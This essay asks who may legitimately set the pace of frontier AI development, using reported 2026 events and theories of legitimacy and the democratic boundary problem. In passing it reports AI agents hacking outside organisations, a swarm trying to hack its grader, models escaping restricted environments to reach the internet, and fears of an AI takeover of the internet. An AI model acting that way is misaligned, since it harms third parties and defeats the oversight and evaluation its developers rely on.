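# Who should set the speed of AI development: the legitimacy of a few companies deciding for the world

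## Who sets the speed of AI development today

A few companies, most of them American, largely determine the pace of AI development, meaning how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI models increase. People in the field call them frontier developers because they train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 12 September 2026) reported that the chief executives of both companies wanted development to slow down.

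What they asked for is called pacing, which means deliberately limiting the rate of progress without necessarily stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, treats pacing as control over when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a specified level of capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes it as companies taking adequate time to align their models (make them behave as people intend) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Only the first definition refers to a jurisdiction, which implies a role for government.

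### The decisions that make up the pace

The speed of AI development results from decisions that each developer makes repeatedly, and no one sets it directly. Outsiders have much more power over some of these decisions than over others.

Developers must first raise capital and buy chips, since training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors. Managers and directors decide how much to raise and spend, and investors can frustrate those plans by withholding their money. Investors did not do so in 2026. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Governments can also intervene in the supply of chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei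 (2026) wants the United States to maintain its export controls, which limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. Those controls slow foreign competitors but leave American developers free to buy whatever chips they can afford.

Next, a company has to start a training run. The first long stage is pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Later stages refine its behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. The company's leaders choose the start date, and they can change it or stop the run. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 and resumed in October after deciding for itself that the repairs were good enough. Anthropic also decided for itself to move the start of a pretraining run from November to January.

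Sources disagree about whether the US government could forbid a training run. AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require American companies to pace themselves, with hardly any preparation. But Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei has proposed giving regulators the power to block training, internal use and commercial release where the risks are unacceptable. That proposal would have little point if regulators already had a settled power of this kind.

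The hardest decision for outsiders to see is whether a company uses a model to help build its successor. The model writes code and helps with experiments, and the next model does so better. People call repeated rounds of this recursive self-improvement. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Amodei thinks models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to in the near future.

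There is some evidence of how much the partial version already matters. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. It estimated, in WPXI's account, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Reuters put it more loosely, that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which makes AI sound like the whole cause. Either way the decision to use a model like this belongs to the company alone. It needs no customer and no announcement. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside examiner with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems, might notice and report it, but has no power to stop it. (How independent such evaluators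 are is a separate matter.)

The rest of the world has its best chance to object when a company releases a model. The company still picks the day, but customers, courts and officials can see what it has done. The White House has evidently intervened against a frontier developer at least once. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), a timeline published in June, follows Anthropic from a long warning essay by its chief executive to what Stan calls "a White House shutdown". Holding back a release costs the company revenue and keeps a dangerous tool away from people who would misuse it. But it does little to slow development if the company keeps using the model internally, because the successor still arrives more or less on schedule.

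### How few the companies are

Five American companies train advanced AI models, though fewer count under a strict definition of the frontier. In October 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) counted Anthropic among "the four main US players". Eleven months later, four consumers filed an antitrust lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) lists four companies in the complaint: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. The fifth company is Meta, the owner of Facebook, which trains advanced models under the name Muse.

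The number of developers setting the pace depends on how much lag one allows. Amodei estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, a lag of a few months limits the list to those four or five American developers, while a lag of a year adds some Chinese ones. Amodei has an interest in this estimate, because the gap to China bears directly on how much delay he can recommend, but he is also one of the few people in a position to know.

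These gaps limit what any single company can decide. A developer can speed up the frontier alone by training a better model than anyone else has, but it can't slow the frontier alone for much longer than its lead, because a competitor will then have the most capable model. So a few companies set the pace through their separate choices, but none of them chose the combined result. The proposals of 2026 were attempts to make the pace something that somebody chooses.

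### The events of 2026

Companies had held models back before anyone published a plan. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a good part of a several-month lead by doing so.

In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI acknowledged the break-in on 21 July, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Over the following two months Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their own models had hacked outside organisations. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging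 Face* (2026).

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, chiefly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown him how a misaligned swarm behaves. The swarm attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading it. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. When others first called for a pause in 2023, he had seen no good use for the extra time because people couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the day. Now he thought that even a year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

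Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access to check its safety practices and whether it keeps its promises, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic immediately committed to this, whatever its competitors did. In the second step, which Amodei called "Democratic Coordination", frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He granted that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. Third, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

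The adjective in the second step describes the countries where the companies are based, but the companies are the ones that coordinate. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. But the quoted statement is about using the technology, while the limits he proposed are on building it.

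Other company heads responded within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and backed access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a Muse model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described a rare moment of agreement among the major labs, with other forces still pushing for acceleration. In an open letter that summer,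 employees of AI companies had already asked for government help with pacing.

On 14 September, Altman said AI progress could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to AI, or if power became concentrated in a single person or company (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). A pact among a few chief executives might help with the first danger while making the second worse.

About a week after Amodei's essay, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security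 concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found routes to the live internet, and OpenAI then closed those routes.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So the same company decided to stop, set the safety standard for resuming, and judged that it had met that standard.

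### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

Amodei's second essay came out on 30 November, eleven days after the share listing. He restated the three-step plan but changed the wording of the second step. In September, companies were to coordinate and governments were to support them. In the new version, democratic governments and industry work together "to govern the pace of AI". He also rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, sketched legislation, and listed things that Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

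The most novel of these is a waiting period. Reuters reports in CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that, for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at developing later ones. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment. He thinks the law should require the industry to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of that minimum, though he says the company may lengthen it. Anthropic also loses less than two weeks of research, because it can still use its older models for capabilities work and gives up only the new model's advantage over them.

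Anthropic's larger commitment was to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where competitors are a few months apart, which is fair given his figures. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing. It also distinguishes the pretraining delay from Anthropic's decisions to postpone the general release of some advanced models and to limit internal use of another during testing.

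The blog Tech Trenches presses hardest on whether outsiders can verify Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will judge when the work is good enough to proceed. The post adds that the share prospectus of 26 October had already listed, among its risk factors, a decision to put off pretraining "for more than a month". As the post concedes, this makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic very probably did move something. It also means that the November announcement was less of a new sacrifice than the headlines suggested. The shares closed up 15.9 per cent that day, but index funds had to buy the stock at the close, so the price is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

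OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would measure capability using perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other tests. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model does. The idea built on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards, and said that its September pause had hurt its competitive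 position.

### The question

Both chief executives have conceded that they should not settle the matter alone. Amodei wrote in his second essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line the commentator thezvi quoted with approval. Altman wrote that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints in full. The post names no body or procedure for making that decision.

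The question of who should set the pace of AI development arises whether or not the present pace is too fast. Even if six weeks was exactly the right delay, someone might still ask what entitled Anthropic to choose between six weeks and none, when people who have never bought its products or shares will live with the result. The same question applies to a company that decides to hurry.

Three concepts help separate the question of who should decide from the question of how fast AI development should go. Legitimacy is the moral right to make decisions that others must live under. A mandate is authority that people give a decision-maker to decide in their name. A decision-maker is accountable when another party can demand reasons for its conduct, judge that conduct by known standards and impose a sanction. Frontier developers already have the practical power to set their own timelines. The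 question is who, if anyone, has the legitimacy to set a pace for everyone: the companies, the governments they answer to, or some other body that would first need a mandate.

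## What makes power over a shared pace legitimate

Anthropic's delay of its next model may have been lawful, good for everyone and popular, but none of that would give the company a right to choose for anyone else. Legality, justice and public approval each resemble legitimacy a little, so it is easy to offer one as proof of another.

### Legality, justice and belief

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argued that a body such as the World Trade Organization isn't legitimate just because states created it by the recognised procedures of international law. Many of those states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, and a government that has no right to rule can't give that right to an institution. For companies, legality is even weaker evidence of legitimacy. Company law lets directors run the company's own affairs, but it wasn't written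 to settle whether they may choose a pace for the world.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, attribute the reversal partly to the board's lack of legitimacy, by which they mean the authority to issue binding orders. They also complained that four board members had explained their decision only in the vaguest terms. Their diagnosis may be right, but the reversal alone can't prove it, because people sometimes defy legitimate orders.

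A decision about the pace of AI is just if it treats people as it should, for example by spreading the risks and benefits fairly. Buchanan and Keohane treat legitimacy as a less demanding standard. People disagree so much about justice that hardly any institution would win general support if it had to be fully just first. Progress towards justice also requires working institutions, so withholding support from every flawed institution would undermine that progress.

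Philosophers disagree about whether a just institution can be illegitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate but unjust, while a just one is always legitimate. Philip Pettit thinks a state can impose a just order in the wrong way and so be illegitimate. Someone who agrees that Anthropic chose the right delay but questions its right to choose is closer to Pettit. But Rawls was talking about institutions as a whole, so he could presumably have agreed that a body with no right to decide may sometimes decide well.

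Legitimacy can also depend on belief. Max Weber, a founder of sociology, called a regime legitimate if the people living under it have faith in it, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) uses the word in much the same way and points out that rulers who lack this faith have to fall back on surveillance and threats. "Perceived legitimacy" is a clearer name for it. It matters in practice because a limit on AI development that nobody respects won't last. But a company can raise its perceived legitimacy with a good essay and a likeable chief executive, and neither gives it the right to set the pace of AI development for everyone else.

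The right in question is a right to rule, which a body needs to set a slower pace but not to recommend one. Buchanan and Keohane define ruling as issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by attaching burdens to disobedience or benefits to obedience. If a body has this right, people have a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to get in the way, whether or not they like each rule. Someone who joined a club and agreed to its rules has such a reason even when one of the rules seems silly. Similarly, a developer that thought a legitimate limit was six months too cautious would still have a reason to keep to it.

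### Four standards

Accounts differ on what gives a body this right. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, divided democratic legitimacy in two, using Lincoln's phrases from the Gettysburg Address. Government *by* the people draws its legitimacy from participation, so binding decisions should come from what the members of a community actually prefer. The legitimacy of government *for* the people depends on results, so its decisions should serve the common interest and deal with problems that people can't solve individually, through the market or by voluntary cooperation. Scharpf also includes individual rights and independent courts under results, because a government that abuses a minority isn't governing for the people.

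A limit on AI development could be justified by its results, because voluntary action handles competitive pressure badly. OpenAI, for example, complained that its September pause had hurt its competitive position. It is harder to justify a limit by participation. Scharpf thinks that majority rule needs a community whose members share a sense of "we", because people will accept losing a vote only if they trust the winners to care about their welfare. The people affected by AI don't all share that sense, so even a perfectly run world vote on the pace would lack something he considers necessary.

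Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, objected that participation and results leave out what happens between them. She called this "throughput", meaning how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation the process of governing is. If an elected legislature authorises an agency to set capability limits, and the agency privately works out with the developers limits that turn out well, voters have had their say and got a good result, but the process was still flawed. Scharpf also asks office-holders to be accountable, but mainly as a means of getting decisions that serve the public. Schmidt is right that the conduct of the process deserves its own test.

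The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by treating their directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. A real authority's directive then replaces some of your own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Raz later added that the matter must be one where it is better to get things right than to decide for yourself (quoted in McBride 2011, *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*). For example, nobody gains authority over your choice of friends just by being a better judge of character.

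The stock example is traffic. Drivers have good reason to avoid each other, and they do so much better by obeying a rule about which side of the road to use than by deciding at each encounter. Developers may be in a similar position. If each has good reason to slow down provided the others do, each would act on that reason more successfully by following a common limit.

Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, thought this couldn't be the whole story. Suppose he would save better for retirement if he did whatever a certain financial expert told him. She would still have no standing to give him orders, and he would have no duty to obey her. Raz agreed that the expert has no such authority but denied that she met his own test for authority. Once she has named the right fund and Darwall believes her, he knows as much as she does about which fund to buy, and obeying adds nothing. McBride infers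 from Raz's reply that the person taking orders must also be able to know that the authority knows better.

Raz's answer applies differently to expert advice and to a common stopping date. An expert who says that a model is dangerous is giving evidence, and once developers have that evidence they don't need her orders. But a directive can create a common date for everyone to stop where none existed, and Raz's account is most convincing here. It does little to settle who should set the date, since an industry body, a regulator or a foreign government could all serve as long as the developers followed it. The test also concerns only the developers, who would receive the directives, so a body could pass it without asking anyone else what they think.

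Buchanan and Keohane wrote their own standard for institutions that operate across borders, where there is no world electorate to consult. They start from a strong presumption that such an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They then add three substantive criteria:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, liberty and subsistence.
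- Comparative benefit: it must provide benefits that people can't get without it. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and would not cost too much to set up.
- Institutional integrity: there must be no pattern of gross mismatch between what it does and its own stated procedures and goals. Their example of failure is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq, in which more than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

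Outsiders usually can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane also require it to be open to challenge. It must publicly explain its more important policies and give critics the information they need to respond. Critics must also be able to dispute the terms of accountability, including who holds the institution to account and whose interests they represent. If an institution persistently refuses to hand over information, Buchanan and Keohane presume that it is illegitimate, much as a buyer suspects a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it. OpenAI hasn't gone that far, but until METR and Redwood Research verify its security fixes, outsiders lack independent confirmation of them.

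None of these criteria is strictly necessary, but the more of them an institution meets, and the more fully, the better its claim to legitimacy. But an institution can be open to challenges and still ignore them. Buchanan and Keohane explicitly don't require everyone affected to take part in evaluating an institution's goals and policies. A body could publish its reasons, reply to every critic and change nothing. Buchanan and Keohane hope that criticism from outside groups and sanctions from national legislatures would prevent this, which is plausible for a trade body that depends on its member states but much less plausible for a company.

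Pettit's standard is stricter about power and depends less on how anyone uses it. His favourite example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald has tremendous power over her but, according to Prospect's *Just freedom*, he denies her nothing and doesn't interfere with her choices. Pettit thinks she is still unfree, because she can live as she likes only while he is willing to let her. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* quotes his 1997 definition, on which one agent dominates another if it has power over them, "in particular a power of interference on an arbitrary basis". Only an outside check on that power can end the domination, even if whoever holds it has good character.

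Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* applies the same idea to the state and argues that people escape its domination only if they control it. By this standard, Amodei's decision to hold back the Mythos model for several months gives Anthropic no legitimacy, however wise it was. The public relied on his judgement, and would have relied on it just as much if he had released the model.

One objection is that this sort of power never goes away. A regulator strong enough to restrain OpenAI could also mistreat it, and whoever restrains the regulator could mistreat the regulator. Pettit needs some point at which people check each other well enough that nobody is at another's mercy, and that point is hard to locate. I think this makes non-domination a matter of degree.

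It is still enough to distinguish a regulator that must answer to courts and voters from a chief executive constrained only by their own judgement.

### Does a company that sets its own schedule rule anyone?

All four standards apply to those who hold power over others, and a company may deny that it does. A company that delays its own model, as Anthropic did, gives orders only to its employees, who agreed to work there. Competitors can still train whatever they like, and customers can go elsewhere. By Buchanan and Keohane's definition, the company isn't ruling, so it needs no right to rule.

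But a decision can harm people who are not required to obey it. Scharpf's example is the Bundesbank's interest rate decisions, which might be legitimate in Germany but could directly affect unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. AI development raises the same problem on a larger scale. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a handful of corporations do most of the development, while the long-term consequences will be global. A lone developer can speed up the frontier more easily than it can slow it, so a company that hurries has more power over everyone else than one that waits.

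Companies also influence public decisions, and Erman and Furendal distinguish two kinds of influence in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. Companies have epistemic authority because officials and the public trust them to judge what counts as knowledge about AI, and market authority because their economic weight sways political decisions. Neither kind comes from authorisation. Erman and Furendal use the term "democratic agents" only for those authorised to decide on behalf of others, either directly, as when voters elect the European Parliament, or by delegation from an elected body. The International Committee of the Red Cross has a delegated mandate because the Geneva Conventions charge it with monitoring humanitarian law. Technology companies have no such mandate, and Erman and Furendal argue that even if they faithfully passed on citizens' concerns,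 their authority would still come from the wrong source.

They do allow companies a more limited role as "agents of democracy", which strengthen values such as transparency and accountability without deciding for anyone. Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators fits that description, provided it isn't just an effort to win customers' trust, but it doesn't bring the company any closer to a mandate to decide for others.

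This is a strong argument against a company that claims to act for the public. It is weaker against one that claims only to run its own business, because lacking a mandate is a problem only if the decision requires one. Abiri thinks some private decisions do, such as Anthropic's choice of the principles on which it trains Claude. He argues that by writing them alone, the company asks the public to trust it with political choices of great consequence. It is less obvious that a training schedule requires a mandate than that a list of values does, but the schedule's consequences could be greater if Amodei is right about the dangers.

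Suppose three of the five American developers agree not to train models above some level of capability until next summer. This is private rule-making, in which companies rather than a public body set common rules. The three have little ground to object, because they consented, and Scharpf cites the Roman maxim that those who consent can't claim to have suffered a wrong.

If the three developers punish a fourth for training a larger model, for example by refusing to share security findings with it, they are penalizing it for breaking a rule that only the three accepted. That is ruling by Buchanan and Keohane's definition. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) is willing to assume that domination of a group matters only through its effect on the individuals in it. On that assumption, the fourth company's complaint would be that of its employees and owners.

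The public's complaint is larger, and it arises even if the three punish no one. While developers compete, a customer who dislikes one company's delay can go to another, and a slow company loses its lead. The agreement removes these limits on delay. Three boards now choose a pace that used to be the unplanned result of separate choices, and it holds for everybody until an outsider catches up, perhaps a few months later. Judging such a pact by the strict definition of ruling is too lenient. Its members intend to control what other people can get, and they should have to justify that much as a rule-maker would. Buchanan and Keohane's criteria suit this purpose fairly well, though they wrote them for bodies of states. Keohane later adapted the standard for places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics.

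A state that passes a statute binding every developer in the country is ruling them in the fullest sense. Developers must obey whether or not they agreed to the statute, and the state can fine or shut down those that disobey. Some philosophers, Rawls among them, hold that legitimacy is mainly about justifying coercion of this kind. On that view, the statute raises a question of legitimacy in a way the lone delay could not. Others tie legitimacy to authority, the claim to create duties for people, so they can also ask whether a pact with binding rules is legitimate.

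The statute also has the best answer to this, because an elected legislature passes it, courts can review it, and the losers can campaign to repeal it. But it also affects people in other countries. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a democratic government is supposed to respond to its own people, not to everyone whose legitimate interests it seriously affects. If Congress slowed American developers, patients in Nairobi might wait longer for a useful medical tool. If it didn't, they would share the risk. They have no vote either way. Whether they should have one depends partly on the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

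A legislature can also vote after others have already set the options. Erman and Furendal complain that debates about AI governance tend to treat it as carrying out an existing agenda, and so overlook who set that agenda. In the autumn of 2026, company heads largely set it. A legislature that only chose between Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's capability thresholds would have the authority to pass the law, but the companies would have done much of the deciding.

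### Speeding up and slowing down

People usually ask for a justification when somebody proposes to slow AI down. Whether going fast needs one as well depends on two arguments that pull in opposite directions. The argument from risk runs as follows:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of grave harm unless they consent, or unless someone entitled to decide for them allows it.
2. Building more capable AI at the present pace exposes people everywhere to such a risk.
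3. Most of those people haven't consented, and nobody entitled to decide for them has allowed it.
4. So developers may not continue at the present pace until someone entitled to decide allows it.

Many people dispute the second premise, but some developers are in a weak position to dispute it. A company whose chief executive fears that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over the internet can't consistently treat how fast it develops AI as a private matter.

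The third premise is close to certain for people outside the countries where the developers work. Inside the United States, someone might argue that voters accepted the risk indirectly by choosing a government that has left developers mostly free. But very few Americans can have had training schedules in mind when they voted, and Buchanan and Keohane say of delegation that at some point the chain between citizens and decisions grows so long that the popular will has only a nominal effect.

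The first premise fails as it stands. Drivers and airlines expose strangers to a risk of death every day, and nobody asks the people under a flight path for consent. The Roman maxim doesn't support the premise either. Under the maxim, someone who consents can't complain of a wrong, but it doesn't follow that everyone who hasn't consented has been wronged.

The premise can be repaired. Driving and flying are tolerable partly because public rules govern them, officials enforce those rules, and the people at risk can press to change them. So perhaps nobody may impose a serious risk of grave harm on others except under rules that those others have some way to influence. This premise is much easier to accept, and it still counts against developers who choose their own speed under rules they also write. But it supports only the weaker conclusion that developers need to come under rules somebody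 else can change, not that they need to stop. Those rules might permit the present pace, or a faster one.

Delaying AI also harms people. If more capable AI would bring a cure a year sooner, some people will die waiting for it, and they didn't consent to the delay, just as others didn't consent to the risk. According to the argument from benefits withheld, anyone who slows AI down must therefore justify the loss to the people who bear it.

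Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means deciding that an institution has a duty to provide something merely because it could and nobody else is doing so. This argument invites that mistake. Anthropic's ability to finish a model in November doesn't show that it owed anyone the model then. People who hoped for the model may be disappointed, but Anthropic hasn't wronged them unless it broke a promise or failed in some duty.

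This defence covers a company that holds back its own work, but not anyone who stops others from doing theirs. A pact may keep a willing developer from building a helpful model, and a statute certainly can. The people who would have benefited then have a real complaint, just as someone with no claim on a stranger's food can still object when a third party stops the stranger from giving it to them. Whoever blocks the model needs to justify doing so, and preventing a serious danger may be a good enough reason.

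A company acting alone needs more justification to go fast than to slow down. If the danger is real, going fast exposes strangers to it, while slowing down only fails to give them something the company didn't owe them. The difference is smaller when a pact or a statute imposes the slowdown, because restraining others also needs justification.

A developer might answer that delaying would also be dangerous, because a less careful competitor would take the lead. That could be true, but every developer can say the same about its competitors, and each is judging its own carefulness.

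Much of this assumes some normal pace from which a developer or government departs. The obvious candidate, the pace that competition produces, changes over time. If Anthropic's pace roughly doubled within a year, as METR estimated, it is hard to see why either year's pace should count as normal. Governments have also shaped the competition, for instance with export controls on chips. Without those controls, competition would produce a different pace, which would be no more neutral.

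A complete halt isn't neutral either, because it would hold back benefits along with dangers and favour whoever had the best model when it began. One could call a pace neutral if everyone would agree to it, but someone would have to decide how to find that out, which restarts the dispute about who decides.

The idea of a neutral pace is partly right. A legislature that forbids training above a certain level uses force against people who were previously free to act, while one that leaves developers alone does not, and it is reasonable to expect an especially good reason for using force. But a government that has heard the warnings and could act on them has also made a decision if it chooses not to, and the people at risk are entitled to ask why. They can't conclude that it should have slowed development just because it had the power to.

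### Four questions for anyone who would set the pace

If every pace of AI development needs some defence, it makes sense to ask the same questions of a company, a regulator, a treaty body or an assembly of citizens.

A good case for a body's right to set the pace of AI development rests on an act of authorisation, such as an election, delegation by an elected body, or the consent of the people its decisions bind. Raz would also accept proof that those people act better on their own reasons by following its decisions. People often cite superior knowledge or urgency alone as well, but both justifications are open to challenge.

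The legitimacy of power over a shared pace depends partly on whom the decision-maker acts for. A rule usually affects far more people than it binds. Three companies can consent for themselves, and Congress can speak for Americans, but anyone who claims to set the pace for humanity has to explain what part everyone else has in the decision.

Legitimate power over a shared pace requires outside checks. Somebody other than the decision-maker must be able to find out what it is doing, dispute the standards it uses and make it stop. Neither a promise to behave well nor a long record of good behavior counts as a check. An evaluator who can look but can't stop anything supplies only part of what is needed.

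The legitimacy of a body that sets the pace depends partly on its results, including how its decisions spread risks and benefits and whether it does what it said it would do. The fair comparison is with other arrangements that people could actually set up, because any institution looks bad beside an ideal one.

Few real candidates will do well on all four, and a strong answer to one can make up for some weakness in another. An elected government may set a clumsy limit and still have the right to set it. But good results are not enough on their own. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that sound outcomes can't fully explain why a democracy has authority, and the same reasoning applies to a company. If every one of Anthropic's delays turned out to be wise, that would be a reason to listen to Anthropic, but it would not give the company the right to decide how long OpenAI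 or anyone else must wait.

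## Who is entitled to a say

If Congress ordered a twelve-month delay in frontier AI development, patients in Nairobi would have no vote. Whether that is a defect depends on who counts as "the people" in government by the people. A vote alone can't settle this, because somebody must first decide who may take part, and holding another vote to decide that would raise the same question again.

Philosophers call the question of who is entitled to a say the boundary problem. Arrhenius notes that democratic theorists wrote very little about it until Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan took it up. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* lists three main answers. A say could go to all and only the people a decision affects, to those it subjects to its rules, or to those who share national, social or cultural ties. The third answer currently has the fewest defenders.

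### Everyone a decision affects

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin reached the all-affected principle by asking why people who share a territory or a history should vote together. He answered that their interests are usually interlinked. If that is the reason, then interests are what matter, and a shared territory is only a rough sign of them. For example, a national fishing quota binds only domestic fishermen, but it also affects how well foreign crews do.

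Goodin returned to this in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, a chapter in a collection edited by Fung and Gray (2024). Living close together tends to make people's dealings with each other more frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain. In Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived, a territorial electorate would have included nearly everyone affected by Japanese decisions. Governments and companies can now greatly affect people far away, so Goodin thinks distance is no longer a good reason to leave someone out.

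Taken strictly, the principle expands very quickly. Suppose the vote goes to everyone whom the decision *actually* affects. Goodin thinks this is incoherent, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide. If Congress imposes a delay, it affects a patient who would otherwise have had a new drug in the spring. If Congress rejects the delay, she gets her drug as expected and perhaps the decision doesn't affect her at all. So nobody can draw up the list of voters until the result is in, and there can't be a result without a list of voters. (Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends the "actually affected" version against this charge.)

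Goodin's remedy is to include everyone whose position *any possible* outcome would change, compared with the status quo, which would include the patient again. But somebody also chose the options. A vote on twelve months or nothing could have been a vote on five years, or on a subsidy to speed up development, and each would affect different people. Since almost anything could go on the agenda, Goodin concludes that the ideal means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

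Goodin knows that nobody could run such a system, and he accepts that privacy should protect people's personal lives and the internal affairs of businesses. He instead suggests international law that would let people claim compensation for decisions made elsewhere that affect them. Compensation might work for a lost job, but it is useless against the danger Amodei describes, because after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody able to pay.

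His conclusion is also less absurd for the pace of AI than for most decisions. A world vote on a bypass in Leeds would make little sense because hardly anyone elsewhere has a stake in it, but the speed of frontier AI could plausibly affect everyone alive. Erman and Furendal argue on similar grounds that the people AI affects should collectively choose the goals of its governance, though they admit that this looks unattainable globally.

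### Everyone a rule binds

The all-subjected principle is narrower, giving a say only to the people a rule binds. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, explains its appeal in terms of autonomy. A state's laws, backed by force, open some options to a person and close off others for years. This creates a continuing risk of domination, and a vote gives some protection against it.

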